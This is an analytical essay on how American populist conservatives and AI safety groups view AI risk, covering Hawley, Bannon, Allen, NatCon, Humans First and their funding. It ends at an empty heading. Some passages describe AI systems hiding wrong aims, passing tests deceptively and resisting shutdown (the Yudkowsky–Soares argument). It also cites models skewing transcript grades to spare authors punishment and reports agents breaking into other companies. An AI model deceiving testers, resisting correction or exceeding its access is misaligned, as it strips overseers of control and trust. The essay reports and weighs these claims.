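Hawley set out his programme for AI in a speech to the National Conservatism Conference in Washington in September 2025. The prepared text begins with Gilgamesh, the mythical king who searches for a plant that will make him immortal, and accuses Silicon Valley's "tech barons" of the same ambition. Hawley traced their transhumanism to the biologist and eugenicist Julian Huxley, who wrote in 1957 that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us". Hawley objected to the elitism of this idea. He thinks an elite wants to overcome ordinary human limits, and that its plans have no place for ordinary people, especially those who work with their hands.

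Most of Hawley's later bills match something he said in that speech. He wanted companies to report each time they replaced a worker with a machine, and he called protecting children the "lodestar" of AI policy. He also said, in a single sentence, that the government should inspect all frontier systems to understand "what the tech titans plan to build and deploy". He introduced the Risk Evaluation Act 25 days later, but evaluations under that bill would mostly look for unintended behaviour rather than examine what the companies intend.

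Hawley also mentioned superintelligence in the speech, but as a step towards people living forever in the cloud. When asked about artificial general intelligence in a February 2026 interview, he again worried about people who hope to live five times as long. This is a form of the religious objection to AI, which applies to systems that obey humans as much as to those that escape human control.

The first question in the same interview, published as Compact's *Josh Hawley We Must Bend AI to Serve the Good*, was about the greatest risks AI poses to the common good. Hawley said that people in the room knew far more than he did about the technical and national security risks, and he put the replacement of workers at the top of his list. The question was open, and he chose to leave the technical risks to others, though we'd expect him to talk about jobs at a summit on labour and AI.

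*The American Covenant's Answer to AI*, a June 2026 essay in the religious journal First Things, is Hawley's fullest account of AI's harms. It closely follows a speech he gave that month (Hawley's Senate office, *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala*, 2026). Hawley doesn't use the word "existential", though Breitbart's headline on the essay called AI an "existential threat". He calls AI a tool and says the question is "whose hands will hold it". He names labour, data centres and children as the three fronts, and writes that the most dangerous frontier of AI today is the home.

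"Left to itself," Hawley writes, AI "will choose the appetite". He seems to mean an unregulated industry rather than an AI with a will of its own, because he goes on to say that AI will gather "vastly more power into vanishingly fewer hands".

The same is true of "AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It", an article he wrote for The Free Press that month. Hawley (2026), in *Hawley Op-Ed*, says his deepest fear is that a few people will use AI to rule everyone else, although the headline could suggest runaway machines. He cites C.S. Lewis's warning that the conquest of nature ends in the conquest of some people by others, and adds, "That, not job loss, is the final stake." AI safety researchers worry about this as well, but this scenario requires an AI that obeys its owners.

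Hawley promotes the GUARD Act by name in both June pieces but does not mention the Risk Evaluation Act in either. He also attacks the idea that experts should govern AI, which is in tension with the Risk Evaluation Act's plan to have federal specialists examine every frontier model. He could reply that the specialists would only report to Congress, and that elected politicians would decide what to do. That division of authority may even be part of the bill's appeal to him.

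In his bills, Hawley asks for less on jobs than he does in his speeches, and for more on loss of control. He says that only humans should drive trucks and that AI shouldn't dispense medicine or argue in court, yet his jobs bill would only count layoffs. That isn't surprising, since bills need cosponsors and 60 votes. He says almost nothing about AI systems that deceive their makers, yet he sponsored the Risk Evaluation Act, which would test for such deception. Even when he announced that bill, he asked for more on loss of control than he talked about.

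### From social media to AI

Hawley was fighting technology companies long before he took up AI. As Missouri's attorney general, he began investigating Google in 2017. In 2019, his first year in the Senate, he proposed a ban on autoplay and endless scrolling on social media. He also wanted to take Section 230 protection away from the largest platforms unless they convinced the Federal Trade Commission that they moderated content without political bias. He published *The Tyranny of Big Tech* in 2021, and in early 2023 he proposed a minimum age of 16 for social media.

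Several of Hawley's bills apply these ideas to AI. The 2023 bill targeted the same legal protection, and he said at the time that Congress shouldn't repeat with generative AI the "mistakes" it had made with Big Tech. The GUARD Act would also keep children away from a product he thinks companies designed to hook them. In his 2025 speech, he listed smartphones, social media and AI as successive transfers of power "from us to them".

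AI safety groups probably didn't create his hostility to the industry, since he had it years earlier. That history is also consistent with sincere concern about AI. Someone who watched social media companies ignore harm to teenagers could reasonably expect the same of companies that sell chatbots, some of which are the same companies.

The Risk Evaluation Act is harder to trace to that record. Hawley's distrust of Silicon Valley helps explain why he was willing to sponsor it, but he never complained that Facebook's algorithms might deceive the company's own engineers or resist being switched off.

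## What does Bannon's circle say AI itself could do?

Steve Bannon and Joe Allen, who spent years as the "transhumanism editor" of Bannon's show *War Room*, have talked much more than Josh Hawley about what AI itself might do. Both men say that AI could escape human control, that a few owners will use it to rule everyone else, that it will replace workers, and that merging people with machines offends God. They tend not to separate these four claims, although the last three could hold even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted.

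### Transhumanism and *Dark Aeon*

Transhumanists hope for longer lives, sharper minds and perhaps an eventual merger with computers. Allen sees transhumanism as an attack on the human race, and he called his 2023 book *Dark Aeon: Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*. He came to the subject through religion rather than computing, having studied at Boston University how cognitive science and human evolution bear on religion, according to Lit Hub's *Joe Allen on Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*.

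Academy of Ideas' *The Darkside of AI* (2025) quotes Allen's book, which describes transhumanism as "the great merger of humankind with the Machine". Allen argues that people would merge with AI and that AI might also develop by itself. He writes about AIs that rewrite their own code, replicate and mutate, which is close to what researchers mean by loss of control. The merger is a separate concern, because Allen would object to a brain implant even if somebody chose it and it worked perfectly.

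In Truthdig's *Machine Learning MAGA*, Bannon describes transhumanists as people who expect a "Homo sapien-plus" after the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI starts to improve itself. Each generation of AI would design a more powerful one, faster and faster, until one is a superintelligence.

In an October 2025 interview with Becker, published as *Steve Bannon*, Bannon named five technologies that he said would together change human beings: AI, robotics, quantum computing, advanced chips and biotechnology. His example was parents enhancing their children to get them into Harvard, which would put people who refused for religious reasons at a disadvantage. The danger in this part of his argument is the change to human beings, and AI is only one of its causes.

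### "Literally out of control"

Bannon also told Becker that AI was "literally out of control", but he was describing an industry that nobody regulates. He said that three or four companies were driving the technology with no guardrails, and that they could reach artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual work, with "no controls at all". An unregulated industry might well build a machine it couldn't control, but he didn't make that argument to Becker.

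He came closer a few days after a conservative conference that December, in an interview with Jon Stokes, who co-founded an AI company and wrote Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion*. "We are summoning the demon," Bannon said, and he warned that nobody could reverse the process once it began. Salon traces the phrase to Elon Musk, whom Bannon despises, in 2014. The image suggests lost control, because in stories people who summon a demon usually find that it won't obey them. The warning about reversal matters because people might get no second chance against a machine that had outwitted them, whereas Congress can break up a monopoly even decades late.

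Stokes was probably too generous in concluding that Bannon meant the same threat as Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known prophet of AI catastrophe. Bannon told Stokes that the fundamental question was "Who controls the country?" and offered the "tech bros" and the American people as possible answers, but not AI itself.

Much of his evidence comes from the executives he distrusts. On *War Room* in 2025 he cited Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as saying AI was at its "Big Bang" moment. He told Stokes about a technology leader who predicted that AI would make all the decisions in less than ten years, and added that he hoped it would be "good AI". But he told Becker that the rise in some technology shares was "AI fantasy" and a bubble as bad as the dot-com boom. He could be right about both, since the internet survived the bankruptcies of 2000. But anyone who thinks the executives are exaggerating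 to investors needs a reason to believe them about superintelligence.

Allen describes machine rule more explicitly than Bannon does, but seems less sure of it. Over dinner and wine with Weiss (2026), in *Two Drinks with. . . Steve Bannon's 'Transhumanist Editor'*, he imagined an immortal politician who shuts down the American economy and lets China take over, which he said he didn't expect to happen. He then imagined sentient computers watching people's every move and keeping them subservient. These were casual speculations, so they aren't much use as forecasts. A year earlier, he had told Salon that the broadcaster Alex Jones took the singularity "entirely too seriously".

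### Lords, workers and the image of God

Bannon calls rule by a few owners "techno-feudalism". Livingston, in *Bannon Talks Techno-Feudalism*, is confident that Bannon took the term from a book by Yanis Varoufakis, the left-wing Greek economist, and notes that Bannon was already using the idea in a *New York Times* interview in July 2024. Varoufakis argues that the owners of digital platforms resemble feudal lords because everyone else has to pay them for access to the places where business happens. Bannon adds a nationalist complaint, telling Becker that technology leaders don't believe in the nation-state and would rather live in a world of networks that they run. He wants to break up their companies.

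He also predicts an "AI jobs apocalypse", and says Wall Street opposes regulation so that it can use AI to eliminate jobs without constraint. The claims about jobs and feudalism strengthen each other, because a company that doesn't need workers doesn't have to bargain with them. Blaze Media quotes Amodei, who runs Anthropic, making much the same point. He said democracy assumes that the average person has leverage from creating economic value, and that without that leverage "things become kind of scary". Both claims assume that AI obeys its owners, since companies would struggle to replace staff with AI that didn't.

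Bannon also objects on religious grounds. He told Stokes that the Holy Spirit makes people in the image and likeness of God, and that men were now trying to do this work themselves. He told Becker that technology leaders are all chasing eternal life, which he called a mockery of God. Salon reports that Bannon called transhumanism a blasphemy of the Holy Spirit (in the Gospels, the one sin God will not forgive), and that Allen thought he meant this more literally than Allen would.

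Rachel Bovard, a prominent conservative commentator on AI policy, called transhumanism a threat "straight from the pathetic boardrooms of hell". But Stokes found that she worries less about superintelligence and extinction than about chatbots corrupting their users and opening "portals" to evil. She is happy for AI to be used as a tool in medicine, transport and research.

The claim about escape and the claim about feudalism are harder to combine than Bannon suggests. If a superintelligence stops obeying its owner, he is no longer a feudal lord and is in the same position as his serfs. The two claims could describe alternative disasters, in which AI obeys either the wrong people or nobody. They could also be linked by the argument that greed makes an accident more likely, which seems to be Bannon's view. He told his audience that "the most irresponsible people" were building AI to gain eternal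 life, money and power.

But then his remedy addresses only half of the problem. If the government split three AI companies into nine, each owner would have less power over the country, but there would be nine teams that might lose control of a model instead of three, and they would find it harder to agree to slow down. Bannon could answer that smaller companies would be too poor to train the most dangerous models, or too weak to fight off a regulator. That might be true, depending on how much a dangerous model costs to train. But antitrust law wouldn't stop anyone from training a cheap one.

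### Compared with the technical argument

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the best-known version of the technical argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting an enormous set of numbers until it behaves well in tests, and nobody can yet tell from those numbers what the system is aiming at. A system with the wrong aim may still pass every test if passing serves that aim. Nearly any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, so a capable system with the wrong aim would have reason to hide it and to resist correction. If the system could also improve itself, it might get so far ahead of people that they couldn't stop it, and it might kill them as a side effect of doing something else. *Book Review*, posted on the forum LessWrong, stresses that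 the argument is about superintelligence built with roughly today's techniques under roughly today's conditions, not every possible superintelligence.

The argument has serious critics. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* objects that the book never shows why a capable AI must come to *want* anything. A note added when the review was republished says a recent Anthropic report suggested that AIs might be starting to do so. Anthropic had asked models to grade transcripts. They gave good grades about 74 percent of the time when told that a bad grade would get the transcript's author punished, but only 3 percent of the time when told that a good grade would. This looks like a preference about what happens to someone else, though it is a long way from a plan to seize power. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) also treats the argument as unproven.

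Bannon and Allen share its conclusion that AI could become powerful, self-improving and impossible to take back. They mostly leave out the middle of the argument, in which training gives a system the wrong aim and testing fails to reveal it. Allen almost certainly knows this part, because he interviewed Soares about extinction risk in 2025. They may leave it out because it doesn't work well on radio.

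The omission changes who seems to be at fault. Calling AI a demon implies that it is evil, but the AI Yudkowsky describes doesn't hate people and could use their atoms for something else. If the danger comes from godless billionaires, a devout and patriotic company might build superintelligence safely. The technical argument implies that this company would probably fail too, because good intentions wouldn't help it understand the numbers inside its AI.

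Bannon's circle adds that people would keep building something so dangerous because they want to live forever and get rich. It also complains that nobody asked the public. Both points help explain why companies might ignore the warning signs, though neither is needed to show that a machine could escape.

### The National Conservatism conference

Speakers made many of these arguments at the annual National Conservatism conference, or NatCon, in Washington in September 2025, where Hawley gave his speech against transhumanism. Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, gave the most direct statement of extinction risk and later posted the text as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (geoffreymiller, 2025).

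Miller covered some of what Bannon leaves out. He said today's leading systems are black boxes with more than a trillion connections, which would take about 130,000 years to read aloud. He also said nobody knows how to make these systems share human interests, and he put the chance that superintelligence would doom humanity at well over 50 percent.

Miller then said that many people seem "weirdly unconcerned" about extinction, so he would spend the rest of his talk on what would happen if humanity survived. He said students would stop learning, and AI would take every job and leave families on welfare. Artificial girlfriends and boyfriends would make human partners seem dull, and people would worship a "sand-god" made of silicon chips. Miller had tailored the talk to national conservatives and evidently thought that extinction alone wouldn't persuade them. Four of the five harms he chose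 could happen without AI escaping human control.

He wanted to shut down superintelligence development worldwide and treat the people building it as traitors and apostates. That goes well beyond Bannon, who later told NPR that he wants regulation but not a halt to American AI development.

Miller also answered the argument that China will build superintelligence if America doesn't. In an ordinary arms race, each side gains by continuing whatever the other does. But if superintelligence would destroy the first country to build it, that country gains nothing by winning, and both sides would rather stop. This reasoning prevents a race only if both governments believe that superintelligence would destroy them. A government that thought it could control superintelligence would still have a reason to race, and would have to worry about a rival that thought the same.

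Miller had already written about extinction risk for effective altruist readers before he gave the talk, and he posted the talk on their forum as an example of how to reach conservatives. It therefore isn't evidence that the American right arrived at the concern independently. He also posted it on LessWrong, where Kaj Sotala liked the goal but thought Miller had demonised much of the AI safety community by listing "Rationalists" among those who treat superintelligence as a god. Miller replied that regulation and treaties wouldn't be enough without moral stigma.

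Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies made arguments that don't depend on AI becoming superintelligent or disobeying people. He attacked the government's stated reasons for speeding up AI, which were to beat China and grow the economy, as the message of "a barren life" that sacrificed the happiness of children and grandchildren. He also made a proposal that was unusual at a right-wing gathering, urging conservatives to work with labour unions because unions have long experience of confronting new technology.

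Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the data-analysis company Palantir, argued at the conference that technology founders were as heroic as the Founding Fathers. Miller then took the microphone and told him that the AI industry shared "virtually no ideological overlap" with national conservatism. Institute for Family Studies' *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* (2025), an extract from a report in The Verge, opens with this scene. The Verge found that by the end of the conference, nobody seemed to agree with Sankar. Some speakers thought society could benefit from AI if it harnessed the technology properly, but nearly all of them were suspicious of the industry.

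In the closing remarks, Bannon allowed that AI could have "tremendous upsides" but called it a "bottomless pit" with a downside nobody understands. That is a vague fear of the technology. The applause came after he went on to say that he didn't want people in Silicon Valley, whose loyalty to America he doubted, making decisions for the American people.

### Allen against Lonsdale

A year later, on September 9, 2026, Allen debated Joe Lonsdale, a venture capitalist and co-founder of Palantir, at a policy event in Dallas. *AI loses a Dallas debate* (Smith, 2026) reports that Allen called a data centre an "incubator for algorithmic immigrants" and said that some had "already broken out and invaded other companies". Miller had made a similar comparison at NatCon, asking why conservatives who wanted strong borders were so relaxed about "alien intelligences" multiplying inside American data centres.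 Allen interviewed Miller around that time and may have picked up the comparison from him.

Allen's line is the plainest claim about loss of control that he or Bannon has made. By September 2026, he could cite a real event instead of a demon or a film. OpenAI had acknowledged that summer that its own AI agents had probably carried out a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But the comparison with immigrants obscures who is responsible, because a company builds these agents and chooses to run them.

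He moved on to children "being deranged" by technology, technology companies gaining control of schools, and relationships becoming synthetic. He complained that billionaires made the decisions without consulting people like him. He also pressed Lonsdale about Palantir's surveillance technology and Lonsdale's support for Ukraine, which have little to do with whether AI can escape.

Lonsdale replied that America had always grown through frontier technologies, and named the railways, the Wright brothers' flights at Kitty Hawk and the Boeing 747. This is a fair answer to the complaint about jobs, since each of those created many, but a weaker answer to the claim about escape, because none of them could break into another company on its own. Lonsdale also suggested that Chinese influence operations were behind the complaints about AI. Allen pointed out that this rested partly on a report about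 200 accounts that hardly anyone had seen.

Smith, who edits Semafor, thought Allen dominated. Allen's audience was hard-right, so his success shows how well the populist case works on the right but not whether it would persuade anyone else. It is still striking that he could tell them the only solution was intervention by "big daddy gummint".

### Ghost stories

Some sceptics think all this is theatre. Stokes, a Christian who believes in supernatural evil, compares the talk of demons to boys round a campfire frightening each other with made-up ghost stories. He doesn't believe in superintelligence. Curtis Yarvin, a writer popular on the new right, said at the Dallas event that Silicon Valley's engineers were "high on their own supply". Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Salon that many of the industry's warnings are effectively marketing, because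 talk of superintelligence helps companies raise money. If Acemoglu is right, Bannon promotes those companies whenever he repeats their predictions.

A warning can be true even if a company profits from it, and some of these objections are weaker than others. Stokes sells software built on AI, and Yarvin's remark was a quip. Acemoglu has studied automation for years, but he told Salon that artificial general intelligence might arrive sooner than the 60 years he once expected.

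Allen made it harder for listeners to take him seriously when he told Weiss that he stands "proudly" in the tradition of the Satanic Panic. That American scare of the 1980s and 1990s about devil-worshipping child abusers sent innocent people to prison.

But lurid language doesn't make a claim false, and religious language about AI isn't limited to the right. Musk has described superintelligence as "basically a digital God", and Religion News Service's *Building God, Fearing Doom* (2026) finds a kind of theology developing in Silicon Valley. Stokes observes that the Vatican and atheist researchers in California are worrying about the same technology. A Catholic who thinks superintelligence would be a false god and an engineer who thinks nobody could control it can both support a law against building it.

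They would stop agreeing if someone solved the technical problem. If a law banned superintelligence until a developer could prove that its system would stay under human control, the engineer would have what she wanted. But the Catholic would still worry about a false god, and Bannon would ask which humans would control the system.

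## Did AI safety groups build this alliance?

AI safety groups did much of the alliance's organising, including calling the meetings, arranging the joint statements and setting up one of its main campaign groups. They did not create the distrust of AI that made the populists willing to join. According to Spitfire News, Joe Allen had spent five years discussing transhumanism with Steve Bannon on *War Room* before he left to help start Humans First. The safety groups had more influence on the texts the populists signed from late 2025 onwards, although loss of control is prominent in some and missing from others.

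### From the moratorium fight to New Orleans

In June 2025 the two sides mostly worked separately against the moratorium. Safety groups supplied legal analysis while Bannon's audience phoned senators. A few people already belonged to both sides. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, for example, had been an organiser in the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009.

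By May 2025, Allen was summing up his views as "Humans First", according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. That year he met Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, who run the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that researches AI risks and lobbies on them. Allen says they began discussing a new group that summer. Those talks probably don't explain the campaign that Bannon and Mike Davis ran in June, and they can't explain the book Allen published in 2023.

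In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it. Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck were among the first to sign, along with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, according to the institute's announcement page (Hardin, 2026, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*).

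Loss of control is central to this statement because its ban on superintelligence depends on whether anyone can show that they would keep control of it. The condition about public support matches Bannon's complaint that nobody had asked ordinary people. A researcher and a populist could therefore sign the statement for different reasons. Bannon could also sign it and still want other American AI development to continue, because the ban would stop only superintelligence.

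The institute then set out to produce something much longer. After a smaller trial meeting in Manhattan, its co-founder Max Tegmark invited people to a Marriott hotel in New Orleans in January 2026. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that about 90 came, and that none of them knew who else would be there until they arrived. Church leaders and conservative academics sat next to union representatives and the progressives who had drafted Bernie Sanders to run for president. Nguyen puts the meeting in early January, but Future of Life Institute's *Keep The Future Human* (2026) dates it to January 26–28. The guest list is still private. Allen was there, but it isn't public whether Bannon was.

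The institute chose not to invite anyone from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs one of its programmes, told Nguyen that companies tend to dominate meetings because of their size and money. At least 94 percent of those present approved each principle. That is a high level of agreement for such a mixed group, though organisers had drafted the principles at earlier workshops and the people most likely to object weren't there.

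### The declaration of March 2026

The result, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), contains 33 principles under five headings. Six of them are directly about control:

- humans should decide whether and how to delegate decisions to AI;
- humans should be able to understand and override AI systems;
- nobody should develop superintelligence until the two conditions from October are met;
- powerful systems must have an off-switch;
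- nobody should design systems that can replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction;
- highly autonomous systems that might be hard to control need independent review before anyone develops them.

These principles go well beyond Josh Hawley's Risk Evaluation Act. The sixth would even require a review before development starts.

The other 27 principles cover subjects including monopolies, bailouts, chatbots that make children emotionally dependent, labels for AI-generated content, and criminal penalties for executives. The declaration has a principle called "Pre-Deployment Safety Testing", but it is about whether chatbots make users suicidal or worsen their mental health.

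So a signature on the declaration is weaker evidence of a fear of losing control than a signature on the October statement. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a labour body, added a statement saying that it supported "the spirit" of the principles and listing its own priorities, most of them about workers. The Future of Life Institute had first listed the whole AFL-CIO as a signatory and had to correct this. Bannon, however, had signed the narrower October statement five months earlier, so his support for a ban on superintelligence did not depend on the declaration's 32 other items.

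The institute announced the declaration on March 4, and about 900 people and more than 300 organisations eventually signed it. The institute had just launched an advertising campaign in five states, including Iowa and Kentucky, with a budget of up to $8 million. As a charity, it can't campaign for candidates, so politicians had no direct electoral reason to meet the declaration's demands.

### How Humans First became a conservative group

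In January 2026, Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, another CAIS staff member, incorporated a California organization that became Humans First. CAIS gave it a startup loan. CAIS staff asked Steinhauser and others who could lead the new group's conservative half, and he recommended Amy Kremer, who had met Allen the month before. He told Transformer that she was rare in being both able to inspire people to act and good with the media.

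Humans First called itself nonpartisan when it launched in March. Kremer led its right-wing coalition, and Alexander McCoy, who had helped organise events for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, led its left-wing one. The group held nine town halls in its first few weeks. At one in a Manhattan church, organisers suggested that AI could surpass human intelligence and kill everyone, Spitfire News reported. But the audience mostly wanted to discuss jobs, children, surveillance and electricity bills, and in its main campaign the group asked politicians to refuse money from AI companies.

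In April, about a month after that meeting, Humans First relaunched as a purely conservative organisation chaired by Kremer. "The left and the right operate in completely different ways," she said in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). In Transformer's view, attacks from the tech right also played a large part, because critics such as David Sacks and Marc Andreessen had influence with Trump, who distrusts groups that are friendly with Democrats. Both explanations are plausible, since a co-leader who had campaigned for Trump's opponent would do little to help the group persuade him.

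The relaunched group's first big project was a letter to Trump in May 2026. More than 60 of his supporters signed it, including Bannon, about three dozen church leaders and the psychologist Geoffrey Miller. They asked for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026). Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed to give the government early access to their models, but the letter asked for testing to be required and for the government to be able to block a release.

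Loss of control is hard to find in the letter. None of the passages quoted by Gizmodo, Axios or the Washington Examiner describes a model acting against its developer's wishes. The letter warns of risks to cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, financial systems, elections, biosecurity and the military, according to Gizmodo's *Steve Bannon Petitions Trump to Review New AI Models Before Their Release*. An escaped model could cause some of the same damage, but the letter also says models may soon "assist in designing bioweapons" or in breaking into infrastructure, which suggests a criminal using AI. The signers say they can't trust the companies to police themselves, and they complain of "unelected elites" experimenting on the public.

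Steinhauser and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute also signed this letter, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. They presumably didn't mind the omission much, because officials with the power to refuse approval could refuse a model that deceived its testers, whatever reasons the pastors had for signing. But officials would have to look for deception first, and examiners who had only the letter's list of dangers to go on might test only for help with bioweapons.

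Trump did not meet the letter's demands. He was due to sign an order on government testing on May 21 but postponed it after Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg lobbied him, Fortune reported. On June 2 he signed a weaker one. It asks some companies to give the government 30 days to review their frontier models before release, but participation is voluntary and the order requires no licence or permit, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. Kremer still claimed it as a win. The letter may have helped keep Trump from abandoning the order altogether, but the White House was already weighing stronger rules before it arrived.

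### Why safety groups wanted Bannon and Kremer

For years the tech right could easily answer warnings about AI by pointing to who paid for them. A conservative could dismiss a researcher at CAIS as the employee of a group that took money from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who gives to Democrats. It is much harder to dismiss Bannon this way. It is also hard to call Kremer a liberal or question her loyalty to Trump, because she helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. She told Transformer that she hadn't known what effective altruism was until "a couple months ago".

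Safety groups also needed a bigger audience. Their donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade trying to persuade universities, think tanks and governments, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Yet the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists now working on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its worries about AI. The same article notes that the movement's new allies don't necessarily share its most extreme fears. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute was still pleased to have Bannon, Beck, Sanders and the consumer activist Ralph Nader "fighting for the same thing".

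The allies gained from this too. Randi Weingarten, who heads the American Federation of Teachers and helped draft the declaration, told Nguyen that her union alone could put only so much pressure on lawmakers, but that they would get nervous if churches and conservatives joined in.

A warning from an unlikely person is persuasive because listeners can't attribute it to her interests or her friends. But she must have reached her view independently, so the more money, staff and drafts a safety group gives its conservative allies, the easier it is for opponents to attribute their warnings to that help. This objection is fairly weak against Bannon, who was warning about AI before anyone from the Future of Life Institute is known to have approached him. It applies more to Kremer, since people from the AI safety world recruited her to lead the campaign.

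### The charge of astroturfing

An "astroturf" campaign looks like a spontaneous public movement, but hidden sponsors organise and pay for it. The conservative writer Jordan Schachtel accused Humans First of being one in March 2026, in The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*. Sacks shared the essay on X during the Manhattan town hall. About 75 people were in the church, and more than 21 million saw his post, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. His description of the group as "a censorship power play" came from Schachtel's essay.

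Schachtel was right that the founders, Zhang and Agarwal, both worked at CAIS when they incorporated Humans First. He complained that the group's website didn't mention them. Jeremy Ornstein, an organiser, confirmed to NBC News that CAIS had "incubated" Humans First and lent it money. The group was open about these ties when reporters asked, but evidently hadn't advertised them. By July, E&E News' *The right rises against data centers* described Humans First as founded by Kremer.

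Schachtel wrote that CAIS had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker that Moskovitz funds. Transformer gives a similar figure of more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, so it has an interest in this subject, though here its reporting supports the critics. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that Moskovitz hadn't given to CAIS for several years and that Humans First had taken nothing from him.

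No one has shown her answer to be false, but Moskovitz may still have paid indirectly for part of the launch, though outsiders can't tell how much. Grants up to early 2024 could still have been supporting CAIS when it made the loan about two years later, and money in a nonprofit's general budget can't be traced to a particular donor. Kremer later told Transformer that the group hadn't repaid the loan and declined to say how large it was. Humans First also didn't answer when Transformer asked about other funders. A nonprofit's tax return for 2026 normally isn't due until 2027 and needn't name its donors publicly.

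**Left-wing staff.** In June the Daily Wire, a conservative news site, revived the charge. Berrien's *Fake MAGA?* pointed to Ornstein's past in a climate group and McCoy's work for Harris, and called the "nonpartisan" label a retreat from the group's "America First" branding. But the "nonpartisan" label came first, in March, and the group became "America First" in April, when it separated from its left wing. Its new advisers included several people who had worked for Trump's campaigns. Berrien also cited the group's use of Action Network, an organising platform for progressive causes, which the investigator Parker Thayer had spotted in its privacy policy. That is an embarrassing leftover for a conservative organisation, but it doesn't show who controlled the group.

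Schachtel's case is weakest on censorship. The May letter asks the government to test models for dangers such as bioweapons and cyberattacks, and the declaration says AI must not curtail freedom of speech. Some of the declaration's principles would limit what a chatbot can say to a child, and a broad enough testing law could let officials punish opinions they disliked. But Schachtel doesn't identify a Humans First proposal that would allow that.

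*The $43 Billion Machine*, published in April 2026 by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, makes a much larger claim. It describes CAIS and the Future of Life Institute as front groups for a network of donors connected to effective altruism and Anthropic. About 86 percent of the total, $37.8 billion, is money that people have pledged but not yet given. The remaining $5.9 billion includes $3.9 billion in grants from Coefficient Giving, which also funds work on global health and farm animals. The total is not the budget of a campaign to regulate AI, let alone the budget of Humans First.

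The report's most striking statistic has also been described in two ways, one of which is probably a mistake. The report's summary says that 99.8 percent of the whole network's $611 million in political donations went to Democrats. In *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence*, Buzzetti applies the same percentage to donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees. Still, if Moskovitz gave $135 million to Democrats and nothing to Republicans, as the summary says, Republicans have a fair reason to be wary of groups he has funded.

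Humans First's pledge is evidence against the suggestion that the group works for Anthropic. The pledge asked politicians to refuse money from 11 companies, including Anthropic, and from anyone who had invested more than $150 million in those companies.

### Who pays the accusers?

Several of the accusers have undisclosed or interested backers of their own. Schachtel is a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, which promotes Trump's AI agenda. According to Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?*, the group announced itself at the end of March with Sacks's endorsement and a claimed budget of $100 million. Schachtel's essay had appeared shortly before, and it isn't clear whether he already had the job. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog hostile to Sacks, says his financial disclosure shows he stands to gain a lot from deregulation. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over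 A.I. Policy Is Brewing* reports that the Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which a former Trump chief of staff oversees.

The industry has also paid for grassroots support more openly than Humans First has. Build American AI, an advocacy group tied to the industry's Leading the Future super PAC, spent $500,000 to $600,000 on advertisements asking people to help America "beat China" by submitting their contact details. It then counted at least 500,000 of those who did as supporters, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement*. A marketing agency working for the group also offered influencers money for posts, for example $5,000 for one TikTok video.

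The safety side also has a large political fund, Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. It sends money to three political committees: one bipartisan, one for Democrats, and one for Republicans called Defending Our Values. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given $20 million of that total. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised the fund for not naming its other donors. Only small amounts had reached Republicans by spring. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the bipartisan committee had passed $300,000 to Defending Our Values and $740,000 to the Democratic committee.

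| Group | What it wants | Known money | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans First | Mandatory testing, fewer data centres | Loan from CAIS | Size of the loan, other donors |
| Public First Action | AI safeguards | $80 million raised by June 2026, by its own account, including $20 million from Anthropic | Most other donors |
| Leading the Future | Light, uniform national rules | $125 million raised in 2025, with Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman among the donors | Little, since super PACs must name donors |
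| Build American AI | The same | $500,000 from Leading the Future by the end of 2025 | Other donors |
| Innovation Council Action | Trump's AI agenda | $100 million, by its own account | Donors |

The accusers' funding weakens the suggestion that only one side has hidden money, but it doesn't make their facts wrong. Schachtel's claim about the founders is correct regardless of who pays him.

### What the money bought

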